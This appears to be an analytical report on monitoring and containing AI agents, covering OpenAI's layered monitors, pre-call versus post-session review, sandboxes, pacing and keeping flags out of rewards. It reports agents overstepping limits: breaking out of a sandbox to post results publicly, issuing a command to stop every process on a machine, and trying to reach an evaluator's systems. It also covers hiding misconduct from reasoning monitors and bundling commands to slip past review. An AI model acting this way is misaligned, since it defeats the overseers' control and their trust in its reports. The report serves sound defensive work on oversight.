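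The March monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, and more. This is a modest test, because employees can report only what they notice. A model may also overlook misconduct by copies of itself. OpenAI's staff said they reduce this risk by checking each session with several monitors, including older models.

OpenAI tested the July monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. Agents don't always repeat their misconduct in a replay, so the comparison with the earlier safeguards is rough. OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. In one of these cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt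 less, but gives no false-alarm rate.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the company's layered internal monitoring. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people. This order lets the check that uses the fewest resources cover the most activity. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and attempts by testers to defeat it.

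In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the company's monitoring as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has since patched all the gaps that affect its production safeguards (Bot Mutiny, *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring*, 2026), but METR has not verified this.

The July monitor stops the session before anyone investigates the alarm, so each false alarm interrupts honest work. The August rules let the activity continue for up to 30 minutes while staff investigate. At 6.6 seconds a step, an agent could take about 270 more steps in that time.

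### Reviewing calls before they run or sessions after they end

The timing of a review determines how long honest users wait and how much harm an agent can do before the review. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in a session, one per step, and the 40th is harmful. At 6.6 seconds a step, the session takes 11 minutes. An operator could have a model review each call before it runs, or have it review the finished session within 30 minutes, as OpenAI did in March.

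Suppose also that reviewing a call takes three seconds, and that the model catches 80% of harmful calls before they run and 95% of harmful sessions afterwards, when it can see what the actions led to. The position of the harmful call is an assumption too.

| | Each call before it runs | The finished session |
|---|---|---|
| Delay added to the session | 5 minutes | None |
| Calls that run from the harmful one onwards, if the reviewer catches it | 0 | 61 |
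| Longest time from the harmful call to its discovery | None | About 37 minutes |
| Harm prevented, per 100 harmful sessions | 80 | 0 |
| Harm discovered afterwards | 0 | 95 |
| Harm missed | 20 | 5 |

If the two reviews' mistakes were independent, doing both would prevent the harm in 80 sessions, discover it afterwards in 19 and miss it in one. Their mistakes would probably be correlated, especially if the same model did both reviews.

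Reviewing a session only after it ends becomes much less attractive as sessions get longer. If the session lasted a day and the harmful call came at the same relative point, the operator might not discover it for about 15 hours. A monitor that reads a session while it is running, like OpenAI's July system, avoids most of this wait without delaying every call.

An operator might also review only the calls that would be hard to undo, such as sending customer data to a stranger, and skip those it could reverse, such as deleting a file that has a backup. If five of the 100 calls were hard to undo, the reviews would add 15 seconds instead of five minutes. The automatic reviewer in Codex works roughly like this, since it examines only calls that need special permission. But someone has to decide in advance which calls are risky, and they may miss a harmful one.

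Reviewing each call can also cost a lot of money, because the reviewer needs the earlier context to understand it. For a 100-step task at the old Opus prices, reading the median context once costs $0.74, and re-reading it from the prompt cache for the other 99 calls adds about $5.90. The agent's own work on the task costs about $7, so these reviews would nearly double the bill. If cost scaled with compute, OpenAI's 20% overhead would add about $1.40. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company won't charge customers for this overhead.

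The operator therefore has its own reason to want the agent to bundle commands. If the agent packed the same work into 20 calls, the reviewer's reading would cost about $1.90 instead of $6.60. At three seconds a call, the added delay would fall from five minutes to one. But the reviewer would have only three seconds to judge five commands, and might miss more.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent with no access to a customer database can't copy it, whether it sends one command a minute or a hundred a second. Limiting permissions is attractive for this reason, and AISI describes a case in which it worked. The institute had misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says it could have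 succeeded if those systems hadn't been built securely.

OpenAI has relied more on such limits since July. According to SecurityWeek, it now runs model-written code in stronger sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. It has also rearranged its networks so that a break-in at one point doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to internal systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes training and testing agents in an offline environment.

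Limits on an agent fail if they contain a flaw and the agent keeps looking for it. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results to a public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit them, whereas earlier models had given up. When OpenAI later had its strongest models attack its new defences, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Such tests let the company fix flaws before other agents use them, but can't prove that none remain.

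Strict limits also make agents less useful. An offline coding agent can't look up a new error message or install a library it wasn't given. And limits can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. A support agent has to open customers' files, so an operator can only judge whether the agent had a good reason to open a particular file.

Limits and monitoring therefore work better together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such a combination, which emphasises sandboxes during research, close monitoring when the company's own staff use a model, and protections against both misuse and misalignment once customers have it.

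### Records, baselines and pace

Because costs shape how agents use tool calls, operators may want to record every command an agent runs, not only every tool call. Splitting the text of a call into its separate programs, as Zhu and colleagues did, would show a command inside a loop only once, however often it ran. A record made while the commands run can show each repetition, when it happened and whether it failed. If the record includes the full output, it also preserves the error messages and table rows that the agent left out. The record also has to cover file and network activity, because a Python program can change files without starting another command.

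No public experiment appears to have measured whether such detailed records expose more misconduct, so their benefit for oversight is an inference. The records would also give monitors many more entries to read.

A monitor can also use an agent's earlier sessions on similar work as a baseline. Researchers have tested only part of this idea, since Lugoloobi and colleagues looked for unfamiliar models, not for a familiar agent that had started to misbehave. Updating the baseline automatically is risky because if an agent's misconduct increased gradually, each new session would look normal beside the last few. Using only sessions that someone has reviewed would reduce this risk.

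The scaffold can control how fast an agent acts, so that the agent can't gain anything by being fast or slow. If the scaffold holds each call until a reviewer has cleared it, the agent can't get ahead of the reviewer. The scaffold can also limit how many requests per minute the agent sends to other people's servers, which would give outside defenders more time to react. Both controls have to apply to the commands inside a call, since otherwise one approved call could send hundreds of requests at once.

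A fixed pace would hide the agent's natural timing from the operator's monitor, but that timing is weak evidence of intent. Delaying honest work is a greater drawback, and long waits could also let the prompt cache expire. OpenAI's July monitor shows that software can pause an agent in real use, but the claim that a steady pace would make misconduct easier to catch is an inference.

### Keeping flags and review delays out of rewards

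Developers who keep a monitor's flags out of training rewards avoid teaching an agent to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, such as working more slowly. The evidence is strongest for monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. Penalising what models wrote in their reasoning made them less open about misconduct, both in Google's training accident and in the experiments that OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises.

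The effect may depend on how strong the pressure is. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read that reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when the flags depend on timing or bundling.

However, developers can hardly ignore what their monitors find. OpenAI turned its long-running model's failures into new evaluations, and reports that improving the model on these made it safer in use. thezvi argues in *openai shares some alignment problems* that developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch one issue after another, but that this process can work if it leads them to the underlying problem.

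Flags can also influence a model without entering its reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three ways the company measures alignment: fixed evaluations, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. If a developer trained several versions of a model and released the one with the fewest flags, it might pick the version that was best at avoiding them. The developer could guard against this by keeping at least one monitor out of both training and model selection, as an independent check. This risk and the suggested precaution are also inferences.

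Developers also need to avoid giving agents an incentive to bundle commands into a call that nobody can review. Reviewing calls before they run makes the problem worse. If each review took three seconds, ten commands sent separately would wait a total of 30 seconds for approval, but only three seconds if bundled into one call. If training also rewarded speed, this delay would push the agent towards bundling. A developer could prevent this by leaving review time out of the reward, and by counting the commands an agent runs instead of its calls.

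Better tools can give agents less reason to bundle commands. Parallel and programmatic tool calls still give the operator a separate request for each action. This may help reviewers catch more misconduct, but that is an inference. A scaffold could also send any call with more than a few commands to a slower, more careful review, so that a very large bundle no longer saved time. The threshold would have to leave room for ordinary work. If it allowed only one command per call, the ten harmless checks would again take over a minute, not counting time for review.
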